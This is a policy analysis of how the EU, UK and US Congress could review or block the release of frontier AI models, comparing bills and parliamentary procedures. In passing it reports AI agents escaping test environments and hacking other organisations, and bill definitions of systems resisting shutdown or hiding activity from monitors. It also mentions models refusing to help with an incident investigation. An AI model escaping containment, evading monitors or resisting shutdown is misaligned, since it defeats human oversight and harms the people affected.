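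Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, Parliament can object to a delegated act only by a majority of all its members (361 of 720), so an MEP's abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote for the Commission's act. The Council needs a qualified majority, which depends on both the number of states in favour and their populations.

Parliament's power to reject a delegated act is very close to the one-chamber veto that the US Supreme Court struck down in *Chadha*, but it is lawful in the EU because the treaty provides for it. If the Commission raised the computing threshold tenfold, exempting most current models from the extra duties, 361 MEPs could keep the old figure, and nobody could veto their vote. They could not choose a different figure, because Parliament can only accept or reject a delegated act. The Commission can also designate a particular model as a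 systemic risk, even one below the threshold, and Parliament has no vote on that.

Parliament rarely objects to delegated acts in any field. The Commission adopts more than a hundred in a typical year, and Parliament has stopped only a small number since its right to object took effect in 2009. In September 2016 it voted 602 to 4 to reject rules on what sellers of investment products must tell customers, and the Commission rewrote the rules. A more contentious attempt failed in July 2022, when opponents of labelling some gas and nuclear investments as sustainable won 278 votes and needed 353. The veto may still have an effect when Parliament doesn't use it, since the Commission may change a draft to avoid an objection. But MEPs seem to succeed when nearly all of them agree, and AI thresholds may well divide them.

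The EU probably could not extend this veto to decisions about single models without changing the treaty. Article 290 covers only acts "of general application", and an instruction to withdraw one company's model is not general. Experience with genetically modified crops suggests that Parliament would have little influence over such decisions without a veto. The Commission authorises these crops product by product under a different procedure, in which Parliament can only state its opposition. MEPs have passed dozens of resolutions against particular crops, and the Commission has generally authorised them anyway.

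### The first requests to developers

The AI Office used its new powers within a month of gaining them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set of requests covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

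In October the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI about the incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. This was not yet an investigation, although Punto Informatico called it one. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

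There is no public sign that the Commission has asked anyone to restrict or withdraw a model under Article 93. The case against the two companies looks legally uncertain, because the Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If it does, a court may have to decide how much of a developer's testing the Act covers.

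EU regulators can also use older laws. Italy's data-protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data in January 2025, and the European Parliament had no vote on that order either.

### What British officials can do now

British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or prevent a release that poses unacceptable risks, according to the UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, but developers are not required to cooperate. At least 13 regulators have responsibilities related to AI, and none specialises in it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

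Several existing powers could still affect a release indirectly:

- Ministers can require a licence to export controlled software or technology, which could cover sending a model's weights abroad but not launching it to users in Britain.
- Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, they can block someone from acquiring a company or a sensitive asset. A sale of model weights might qualify, but an ordinary public launch would not.
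- The data-protection regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data.
- Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to block an online service that breaks the Online Safety Act.

In early 2026, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made with the Grok chatbot, and the UK data-protection regulator opened one into X and Grok's developer, xAI. Both concerned particular harms to people, not whether the underlying model was too capable to release. The UK competition regulator has acted more gently. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that Meta changed the terms of its Muse agent to make them fairer to British consumers, and that the regulator said it would keep monitoring the service.

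None of these powers would have let a minister hold back Claude Mythos Preview on the grounds that it was too good at hacking. Two parliamentary committees have asked for powers that would come closer to allowing this.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on September 14, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, wanted to ban some uses of AI and require prior approval for other systems with a high risk of harming human rights. It also proposed banning the development of very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The new regulator would test systems before they reached the market and withdraw risky ones. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*,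 doubt that one regulator could know enough about fields as different as healthcare and legal services.

In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further on frontier models. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed the lack of powers "to restrict or halt deployment" among ten gaps in British law. The proposed regulator could delay or prohibit a launch and suspend a service already running, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable and answer to Parliament for that general standard, AISI would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits and decide about each model.

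### How Parliament votes on ministers' rules

If Britain did create a power to block models, the statute would have to specify who exercises it and in what form. Parliament doesn't normally vote on a regulator's order to one company, which the company would contest before a court or tribunal. It can vote when a minister acts through a statutory instrument, a legal rule made under powers in an existing Act. Statutory instruments have three main procedures.

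Most instruments follow the negative procedure, a disapproval procedure in which an instrument stands unless either House votes against it within 40 days, not counting long breaks. A minister's order blocking a model could take effect at once. The government largely controls the Commons timetable, so opponents of an instrument may never get a debate on it.

Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must usually approve an instrument before it takes effect. An emergency variant lets the instrument take effect immediately, but it lapses unless Parliament approves it within a set period, often 28 or 40 days. Ministers used this variant for many pandemic restrictions, and it would suit an urgent block on an AI model better than a procedure that requires a vote first.

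The super-affirmative procedure adds a stage of consultation. In one version, for orders that cut regulatory burdens, the minister publishes a draft, has to consider what committees and others say about it over 60 days, and may then revise it before the final vote. Of the three procedures, only this one gives Parliament a formal chance to get the text changed, because MPs and peers can almost never amend an instrument themselves. It would probably be too slow for a decision about a single model but could work for setting the thresholds that determine which models need approval.

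In practice, Parliament accepts nearly every instrument. The House of Commons last rejected one in 1979, when it voted down an order ending price controls on paraffin. Ministers have put tens of thousands of instruments before it since then. The House of Lords, where no party has a majority, has since rejected a few, but it usually holds back because its members are unelected.

The closest British parallel to a vote on a named AI model may be the banning of terrorist organisations, which requires an affirmative instrument. In July 2025 MPs voted 385 to 26 to ban the protest group Palestine Action. The home secretary had put it in the same order as two violent far-right organisations, so MPs who objected to banning it had to vote against banning all three. A minister could bundle AI models in the same way unless the statute required a separate instrument for each.

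### When the government holds the majority

A British prime minister holds office because a majority in the House of Commons supports the government, so when the Commons reviews a minister's decision, most of the MPs voting belong to the minister's own side. Ministers also sit in Parliament and expect their party's MPs to vote with them. In the United States, voters elect the president separately from Congress, so the opposition can control both chambers, as it will from January 2027.

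The UK Parliament does not face the biggest legal obstacle that Congress faces. No president can veto its bills, so MPs never need a two-thirds majority to override a veto. A simple majority in each House can also pass a law about a single company, and British courts cannot strike it down. Parliament did something similar in one Saturday sitting in April 2025, when it gave ministers power to keep British Steel's blast furnaces running. But the government had asked for that law. If the government had opposed the bill, it would almost certainly never have reached a vote.

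AI legislation has depended on the government in the same way. Ministers promised a law on the most powerful models in the 2024 King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for the session, but left it out of the 2026 speech, as the charity Glitch notes in *AI: Regulating For Rights*. Individual members have introduced several bills, most recently an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. Such bills rarely become law unless the government makes time for them.

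British MPs have most of their influence before a formal vote. If enough of the governing party's MPs threaten to rebel, ministers may change or withdraw a proposal to avoid losing. Select committees can also criticise the government publicly without endangering it. Seven of the 11 members of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee belong to the governing Labour Party, yet they endorsed a report saying that the country lacks the power to stop a dangerous model.

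That pressure has had limited results so far. In late November the government replied to the human rights committee but did not commit to an AI bill or a statutory regulator. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told senior MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* says he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked developers to be transparent and work with AISI.

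The Commons can defy a government that lacks a reliable majority. In 2019 MPs took control of the timetable from a minority government and passed laws on Brexit that ministers opposed. The Lords can obstruct even a strong government. In 2015 they voted to delay cuts to tax credits, a benefit for people on low incomes, and the chancellor dropped the cuts a month later. A vote in Parliament on AI models would be most likely to overturn a minister's decision under a minority government, or if a determined majority in the Lords opposed the decision.

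## The case for letting Congress vote on individual decisions

In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration decided which finished models could launch, when, and which customers got them first, without having published standards for these decisions. Supporters of a congressional vote object to one office having that much control, whoever holds it. The Center for American Progress wrote in August that no president should be able to "exercise sole power over such powerful tools".

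Adam Conner, who wrote the proposal, thinks secrecy makes favouritism easy. Officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" and give it the newest models before an election, while denying them to the Democratic committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Both examples are hypothetical. Conner allows that the June action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but argues that the secrecy gives outsiders little reason to trust it.

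Chip exports have already produced an allegation of this kind. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25% cut. Representative Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, says a reported $25 million gift from Nvidia towards the White House ballroom came some months earlier (*Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, The Business Times). The timing alone proves little, since David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, had a strategic argument for the sales. But if the administration had been required to notify Congress, members could have examined the reasons before the sales began.

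### What the Center for American Progress leaves undefined

Conner wants a statute that gives the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. These limits would cover open-weight models and apply "regardless of the authority used", so officials could not avoid the statute by using export-control law again.

The override is the least developed part of the proposal. Conner doesn't say how many votes it would take, whether Congress would face a deadline, or what would happen to the model if Congress did nothing. He also doesn't say how long a temporary restriction could last, which may matter more than the vote. A restriction that expired after 30 days would usually end before Congress could pass anything, whereas one that lasted a year would make an override much more useful. If the override took the form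 of a disapproval resolution, the president could veto it, so it would be weakest against the kind of president Conner is worried about.

The proposal also covers only restrictions. If officials hastily cleared a favoured company's model, Congress would have nothing to override. The override also might not cover informal requests like the one that limited GPT-5.6, though Congress could at least require officials to disclose them.

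Conner names two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. Representative Lori Trahan published a revised outline of the Frontier Act in November. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the bill would have independent assessors examine the largest developers and let the Commerce Department order a company to fix problems after notice and a hearing. That would answer some of Conner's complaints about process, but an official would still make the decision.

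### Breyer and Schoenbrod on responsibility

Supporters of a vote also think elected members should go on record on decisions this important. That argument is much older than the dispute over AI. In a 1984 lecture, *The Legislative Veto After Chadha*, Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, considered what Congress could use in place of the legislative veto. He described an approval procedure in which each chamber's rules would guarantee a quick vote without amendments. This would preserve much of the old veto's effect while complying with *Chadha*. Breyer was mainly showing that Congress could lawfully adopt the procedure rather than recommending that it do so.

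In *Power Without Responsibility* (1993), the law professor David Schoenbrod argued that legislators delegate hard choices so that they can take credit for the benefits and let officials take the blame for the costs. He had earlier been an environmental lawyer trying to get lead out of petrol, and he came to blame Congress for much of the delay. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, members voted for healthy air, which was popular. Removing lead would cost refiners and drivers money, and members left the decision about it to the Environmental Protection Agency. When the agency moved slowly, they could criticise it without having voted on lead. Schoenbrod wanted legislators themselves to vote on the rules.

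Congress is in a similar position on AI. The members who wrote to Lutnick in June could ask for his evidence against Fable 5 without having to say whether people should be able to use it. They could later have blamed Commerce for clearing the model if someone used it in a serious attack, or for banning it if the ban helped a foreign competitor. A recorded vote would make it harder for members to avoid taking a position and then blame Commerce for the outcome.

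Schoenbrod's argument calls for a procedure that forces a recorded vote. It gives much weaker support to a disapproval procedure, under which members who would rather not choose can let the deadline pass and the decision stands without a vote. An unrecorded vote, like the House's vote to deport Chadha, would not be enough either.

### The REINS Act

The REINS Act, which the House has passed several times since 2011, would apply Breyer's procedure to major regulations. Its usual version covers rules with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year. Both chambers would have to vote under tight deadlines, and a rule that Congress had not approved within 70 session days would not take effect. The president could put an urgent rule into force for 90 days without approval. Congress could put the same 90-day limit on the temporary power in the Center for American Progress proposal.

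In *The REINS Act: Unbridled Impediment to Regulation* (2015), Ronald Levin, a professor of administrative law, objected that the bill would let one chamber block a lawful rule for any reason, including hostility to the president. An agency, by contrast, must give reasons that a court can review. In a divided Congress, this power could stop good rules along with bad ones. Critics also doubt that members can master the long technical records behind major rules.

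Defenders, including the law professor Jonathan Adler, reply that agencies issue only about 50 to 100 major rules a year, few enough for Congress to vote on each. They also argue that the bill is meant to guarantee a vote so that members can no longer avoid responsibility for regulations made under powers Congress granted.

The reply about numbers also applies to AI, but Levin's concern about motives is more serious there. Members voting on one company's model may like or dislike the company, or its chief executive, for reasons unrelated to safety. A guaranteed vote would show voters how members voted without making them give good reasons.

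### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The bills that have done most to bring such votes into AI policy cover the chips used to train and run models, not the models themselves. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. Its sponsors wanted Congress to oversee sales of advanced chips to hostile countries as it does arms sales. They argued that "technologies that shift military power require congressional oversight" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance*, 2025). The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on January 21, 2026, with one member voting present.

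The bill has two tiers, as explained by Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*:

- **Covered chips**, such as Nvidia's H200, need a licence for each sale to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or another designated country. Commerce must notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving a licence. Congress can block the sale by enacting a joint resolution in that time. If it does nothing, Commerce can issue the licence.
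- **Restricted chips**, such as Nvidia's top Blackwell models, are too powerful to sell to those countries at all. Commerce must refuse every licence, with no waiver and no vote in Congress. This tier also catches less powerful chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, if they reach the processing thresholds for covered chips. This stops manufacturers from designing new chips to fall just below the higher limit.

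Mast offered a detailed version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require Commerce to give the committees the licence application and tell them the quantity, the buyer and the conditions. Commerce would also have to certify that the buyer will not help a hostile military or intelligence service, and that the sale will not leave American customers short of chips or harm national security. It would have to send Congress the analysis behind each certification.

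Mast's bill would give Congress a weaker vote than the bill's publicity suggests. Congress would have to enact the resolution within 30 days. If the president took all the time he is allowed to consider it, both chambers would have to pass it within about 18 days and would have no time to override a veto. The bill also provides no expedited procedure, so opponents in the Senate could keep debating until the deadline passed. The arms-sale law on which Mast modelled the bill does protect senators' ability to get a vote, though Congress has never blocked a sale that way.

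The summer rule also seems to contain a drafting mistake. Commerce must wait 60 days if it notifies Congress between July 10 and September 7, when members are often away. But the deadline for enacting a resolution apparently stays at 30 days, so the extra month would not help Congress use the procedure.

Congress can already pass an ordinary law to stop a chip sale. The House text mainly adds notice, evidence and a delay, which could still be valuable. Khawam argues that notification brings decisions into public view and makes an administration use political capital on each controversial sale.

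### The White House's objections

A resolution under the bill could only stop a sale, and the House could not enact one alone. Sacks endorsed a social media post that called the bill an attack on presidential authority, replying "Correct". Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that the activist Laura Loomer complained that it "hands veto power to Congress". She also warned, mistakenly, that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, could "greenlight" sales to China if his party won the House, which it has since done. Jeffries has in fact called for export controls in the final defence bill, according to Kasanmascheff.

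The constitutional objection is that the bill intrudes on the president's power over foreign affairs. Khawam answers that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and that the president's authority over these exports comes from statutes. He adds that no court has struck down the similar procedure for arms sales. This answer seems right, and it would be at least as strong for a model released to the American public, because the president would have less reason to claim he was conducting foreign policy.

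Sacks also thought the restrictions themselves were a mistake. He wanted Chinese AI to run on American chips because he thought cutting China off would encourage it to build its own. Mast told him, "I advise the opposite." FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, warns in *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Neither position on selling chips settles whether the president or Congress should decide.

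In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman gives a better reason to be wary of Congress. In 1998 he voted for a law that treated commercial satellites as munitions in order to keep the technology from China's military. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and the US industry suffered. Khawam cites the same law as evidence that Congress has the power to tighten export controls.

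The satellite example is mainly evidence against the bill's flat ban on the most powerful chips, because Congress imposed a general rule in 1998 and did not vote on individual sales. Khawam sees a strong case for replacing the ban with notice and review. A ban can long outlast the reasons for it because Congress never gets around to repealing it.

### The vote may disappear from the defence bill

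Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced their own version in April. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) keeps the House bill's two tiers, certifications and 30-day wait but leaves out the joint resolution. Congress would learn about a proposed sale and have time to object, but it would gain no special power to block the sale.

Banks then got a version into the Senate's defence bill in July. The summary in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) lists an 18-month ban on exporting the most advanced chips and a duty to certify facts to Congress before licensing less advanced ones, but it mentions no vote. The defence bill the House passed had no comparable provisions, so negotiators had to decide whether to include OVERWATCH in the final text.

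In early December they reportedly agreed to do so. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Negotiators had not yet released the text, and the defence bill still had to become law. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months, which resembles the Senate version. The best-known bill for giving Congress a vote on AI exports may well become law without that vote. Congress would not lose much, because the House clause added so little to its existing power.

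### Bills that require approval for each export

H.R. 5022, a House bill, and an amendment by Representative Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, also concern chips but are stricter. Both would require Congress to approve each export, so a sale could not go ahead if Congress did nothing. This default would appeal to someone who thinks nearly all such sales are dangerous, because it effectively bans them while letting Congress make exceptions.

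Requiring Congress to approve sales also comes closer than OVERWATCH to what Breyer described. But unless each chamber's rules guaranteed a vote, members could block sales by never voting, and so avoid the public responsibility that Schoenbrod wanted them to take.

### If the same text governed AI models

Congress would have to do more than replace the word "chip" to make OVERWATCH work for models. Mast's text bars Commerce from issuing general licences, so officials must approve sales to particular buyers. A public launch may have millions of users, and there is no quantity to license. Drafters would have to make each licence cover a version of a model instead, and decide which updates were large enough to need a new one.

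A more serious problem is that OVERWATCH reviews only approvals. Under it, Congress could not have voted on Commerce's decision to block Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but the models' return would have been delayed. If Commerce had notified Congress on June 30, access could have resumed on July 30 at the earliest, instead of July 1. If Commerce had sent notice for GPT-5.6 on July 8, the wide launch could not have happened before August 7. Notice on July 10 would have triggered the summer rule and pushed the launch to September 8.

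Supporters of the Center for American Progress proposal would therefore have to add a separate procedure that could actually bring decisions to block a release to a vote in both chambers. Neither procedure would cover a developer's own decision to withhold a model.

When Commerce holds up a chip sale to China, the delay mostly hurts the seller and the Chinese buyer. Holding up a model would also hurt American businesses and the security teams that want to use it to fix software. Mast's text has no emergency waiver. Khawam thinks that is defensible for chips because he sees no plausible emergency that would require sending them to China, Russia or Iran. The omission would be much harder to defend for a model that could help American hospitals repair their systems during a cyberattack.

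The flat ban would be drastic if Congress applied it to models. Commerce would have to refuse every model above a capability threshold, whatever its safeguards, and new models would face a lower threshold than older ones. Developers generally release new frontier models because they are more capable, so this could amount to a ban on releasing them. The bill also locks its thresholds for at least two years after the administration sends Congress an AI strategy. Engineers can measure a chip's processing performance in agreed units, but they have no comparable measure of how dangerous a model is.

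The certifications would transfer best to decisions about AI. Before clearing a model, Commerce would have to explain in writing why it thought the release was safe and send Congress the supporting analysis. Congress could require a similar explanation and analysis before a non-urgent block, or within days of an urgent one. Members spent much of the summer of 2026 asking for this kind of information.

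An approval rule like the one in H.R. 5022 could still let one person hold back a model, which is the problem its supporters want to solve. If the Speaker of the House or the Senate majority leader controlled the timing of the vote, either could block a model by not scheduling one. To prevent that, the procedure would have to guarantee a recorded vote by a fixed date, and each chamber would have to keep that rule even when its leaders wanted to avoid a vote.

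## The case for general rules applied by agencies and courts

Congress could avoid these scheduling fights by voting once, on a standard and a procedure, and letting an agency decide on each model. Courts would correct the agency's mistakes. Congress already regulates medicines this way. It requires new drugs to be safe and effective, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether each drug meets that standard. Members of Congress often complain about particular drugs but don't vote on them. A company that disagrees with the FDA's decision can sue.

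Supporters of this approach share most of the Center for American Progress's complaints about the summer of 2026 but disagree about the remedy. They argue that Commerce had no proper standard to apply to Fable 5 and no procedure to follow, and that a vote in Congress on that one model would not have provided either.

### The call for a statute

The five senators who questioned the administration in August asked for a "statutory framework" rather than a vote on individual models. Their letter, released by Senator Schiff's office, is largely about predictability. The senators argue that cloud providers, business customers and allied governments will plan around the uncertainty if they cannot tell when officials might cut off an American model, and that some will turn to Chinese models.

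The evidence for this is thin so far. The senators note that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June directive, but share prices move for many reasons. They also note that the company that OpenAI's agents hacked in July had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused to help. Those refusals were a real problem, though they came from the developers' own caution. The senators suspect that fear of the government makes developers more cautious than they need to be.

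One of their questions, which a general rule could settle, was how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) from a flaw the developer can fix and from a capability that is unacceptable in itself. If a rule had treated jailbreaks as faults to repair without withdrawing the model, Fable 5 would probably have remained available.

Soon after the directive, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, made a fuller case in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He argues that the government improvised with powers designed for other purposes, which was a serious problem even if the government was right about Fable 5. He also thinks the government needs practice, because AI could pose grave national-security risks within ten years, possibly within two, and an agency cannot build the expertise to deal with them in a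 few months. He therefore wants the government to start now by writing rules and supervising audits.

### The Great American AI Act

Bullock was writing about the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would have received $100 million a year and its own legal status.

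The licences matter because the developers would pay the auditors. Illinois has passed a law that requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Bullock expects auditors there to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. A federal agency could set minimum standards for audits and take away the licence of an auditor that approved everything.

He still thought the draft would do more harm than good as written. It did not clearly require a developer to act on an auditor's findings. For three years, it would also have blocked state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. He expected courts to read this provision broadly enough to strike down many laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. He would have accepted federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports that replaced only state rules on the same subjects.

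The draft would have left Congress with strong control over the audit and transparency duties, which would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Members would have had to decide whether the duties worked, without voting on individual models.

The sponsors then split up the draft. In July, the House Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte and Trahan introduced the rules for the most powerful models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23.

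### Three bills compared

The two main alternatives to the FRONTIER Act are the AI Kill Switch Act and the American AI Security Act. All three leave the decision about a model to the executive branch, but they differ a good deal in what the official must show and what happens if the official runs out of time.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
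| Who decides? | Homeland security secretary | National Security Agency (NSA), under rules that Commerce writes | Commerce secretary |
| On what trigger? | An incident that has already happened | A planned release or substantial modification | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| How fast? | Immediate order; reconsideration within 5 days of a request | 30 days, or 60 with an extension | Immediate order; hearing decision within 30 days of a request |
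| What if the deadline passes? | The request fails and the order stands | The developer may release the model | The order lapses after 45 days at most, or 90 for a final order |
| What does Congress keep? | A report on each order | No special role in MeriTalk's account | A copy of each order within 3 days, and reports twice a year |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the homeland security secretary order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

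The secretary could act only after a "covered incident", such as a system resisting a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding its activity from a monitor, or pursuing a goal nobody intended. Unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of economic damage would also count.

Because these triggers depend on what a system has already done, the secretary could not hold back a new model merely because it was dangerously good at hacking. He could not have used the power against Fable 5 either, since the worry was that people would bypass its safeguards. But the bill does not stop officials from using other powers, so Commerce could still have sent its export-control letter.

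The bill might not even have covered the breach that prompted it. It bars the secretary from acting on incidents in structured testing, and it applies only if the company offers the system to outsiders. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that once the agents have escaped, a test is no longer "in a controlled environment", as the bill's definition of red-teaming requires, but that argument would not satisfy the requirement that outsiders have access to the system.

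The appeal procedure favours the government. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, during which the order stays in force, and the request fails automatically if the secretary does not answer within five days. The company can appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order. The order does not expire, and the court has no deadline to rule. The secretary also has no deadline for reporting to Congress, so an official could keep a system off for months by doing nothing.

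Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in January. If it doesn't, he will have some influence over what happens next, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-ranking post.

### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. It is the only one of the three that would require a review before release. According to MeriTalk, a developer would have to give the NSA the model and details of its training, safety tests and launch plans. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon.

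Gottheimer's proposal would generally require developers to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, in effect turning the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409 into a form of licensing. He argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. US merger law has a similar default. Companies notify the government of a large merger, wait 30 days, and may then complete it unless officials ask for more information or persuade a court to stop them. The rule prevents an agency from blocking a merger by failing to act, and it would do the same for the release of an AI model.

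A court can sometimes break up a merged company, though, while nobody can recall model weights from everyone who has downloaded them. An overworked NSA could let a dangerous model out by falling behind. Drafters could reduce that risk by applying the default only to models that run on the developer's own servers, where the developer can switch them off later, and requiring an actual decision before anyone publishes weights.

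### How a FRONTIER Act order would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would not require developers to get permission to release a model. Developers above certain revenue and spending thresholds would have to publish a safety plan and follow it. For those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, a licensed auditor would also judge whether the plan was good enough and report to the Commerce Department at least every six months. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

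The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight.

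The procedure has two stages:

- **A provisional order** lasts up to 45 days and needs only a preliminary determination. The secretary must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger leaves no time. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- **A final order** lasts 90 days and needs a written finding that sets out the facts. The secretary can renew it, but only by making a new finding each time.

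Every order must state what would get it lifted. If the secretary lets a provisional order expire, he cannot issue another on the same facts.

Under these rules, Lutnick would have had to explain why the danger to the public in the June episode left no time for notice, and tell Anthropic what would end the restriction. Four congressional committees would have received the order by June 15. House members relied on public accounts when they wrote to Lutnick on June 18.

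However, a court would probably not have reviewed the order. Judges could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds, and Commerce lifted the June controls after 18 days. A secretary could shut down a new model for six weeks, let the order lapse and never have to defend it to a judge. The AI Kill Switch Act is better on this point because it lets a company go straight to the appeals court.

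It is also unclear whether the legal standard would have protected Fable 5. Anthropic's best argument was that weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. But the bill exempts publicly accessible information only if it is available from a source "other than a foundation model", and Haiku is a foundation model. Anthropic would have had to argue that the help was already "publicly available" in some broader sense that the bill does not define.

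The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a risk of harm. Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now or soon, but the harm could be years away. A secretary might then be able to find that many models with advanced hacking skills pose an imminent catastrophic risk. Courts may well read "imminent" more strictly, but Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring that the harm be likely within a stated time.

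### Closing off other routes

The exclusivity clause is the most useful protection against improvised restrictions. It makes these orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and a developer could sue over it. The clause covers any action with the purpose or effect of limiting a model, so it probably covers informal requests like the one that delayed GPT-5.6, though the developer would have to be willing to sue.

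Officials could still avoid the clause by giving a different reason. A secretary could cite the same export-control grounds as in June without mentioning a catastrophe. The developer would then have to prove that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the secretary's real motive. The Center for American Progress wants limits that apply whatever power officials use, which would be harder to evade.

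On November 19, Trahan published a revised outline, without full text, under which Commerce could order developers to correct problems. This seems to answer Bullock's complaint that developers could ignore their auditors. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

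### What Congress would still have to decide

The FRONTIER Act has the weakness that Schoenbrod saw in the Clean Air Act, because it states a goal few people would oppose and leaves the hard trade-off to others. Auditors would have to judge whether a developer's safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". The test is sensible, but the bill has no scale for comparing, say, faster medical research with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a deadly epidemic. A private auditor hired by the developer would initially make that comparison.

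Congress could write a more specific standard, such as a maximum tolerable probability of a disaster of a given size, although nobody can yet measure such probabilities well for AI. It could also list capabilities that a developer must not release without particular safeguards. A list would go out of date sooner than a broad standard, but members of Congress would at least have made the choice themselves.

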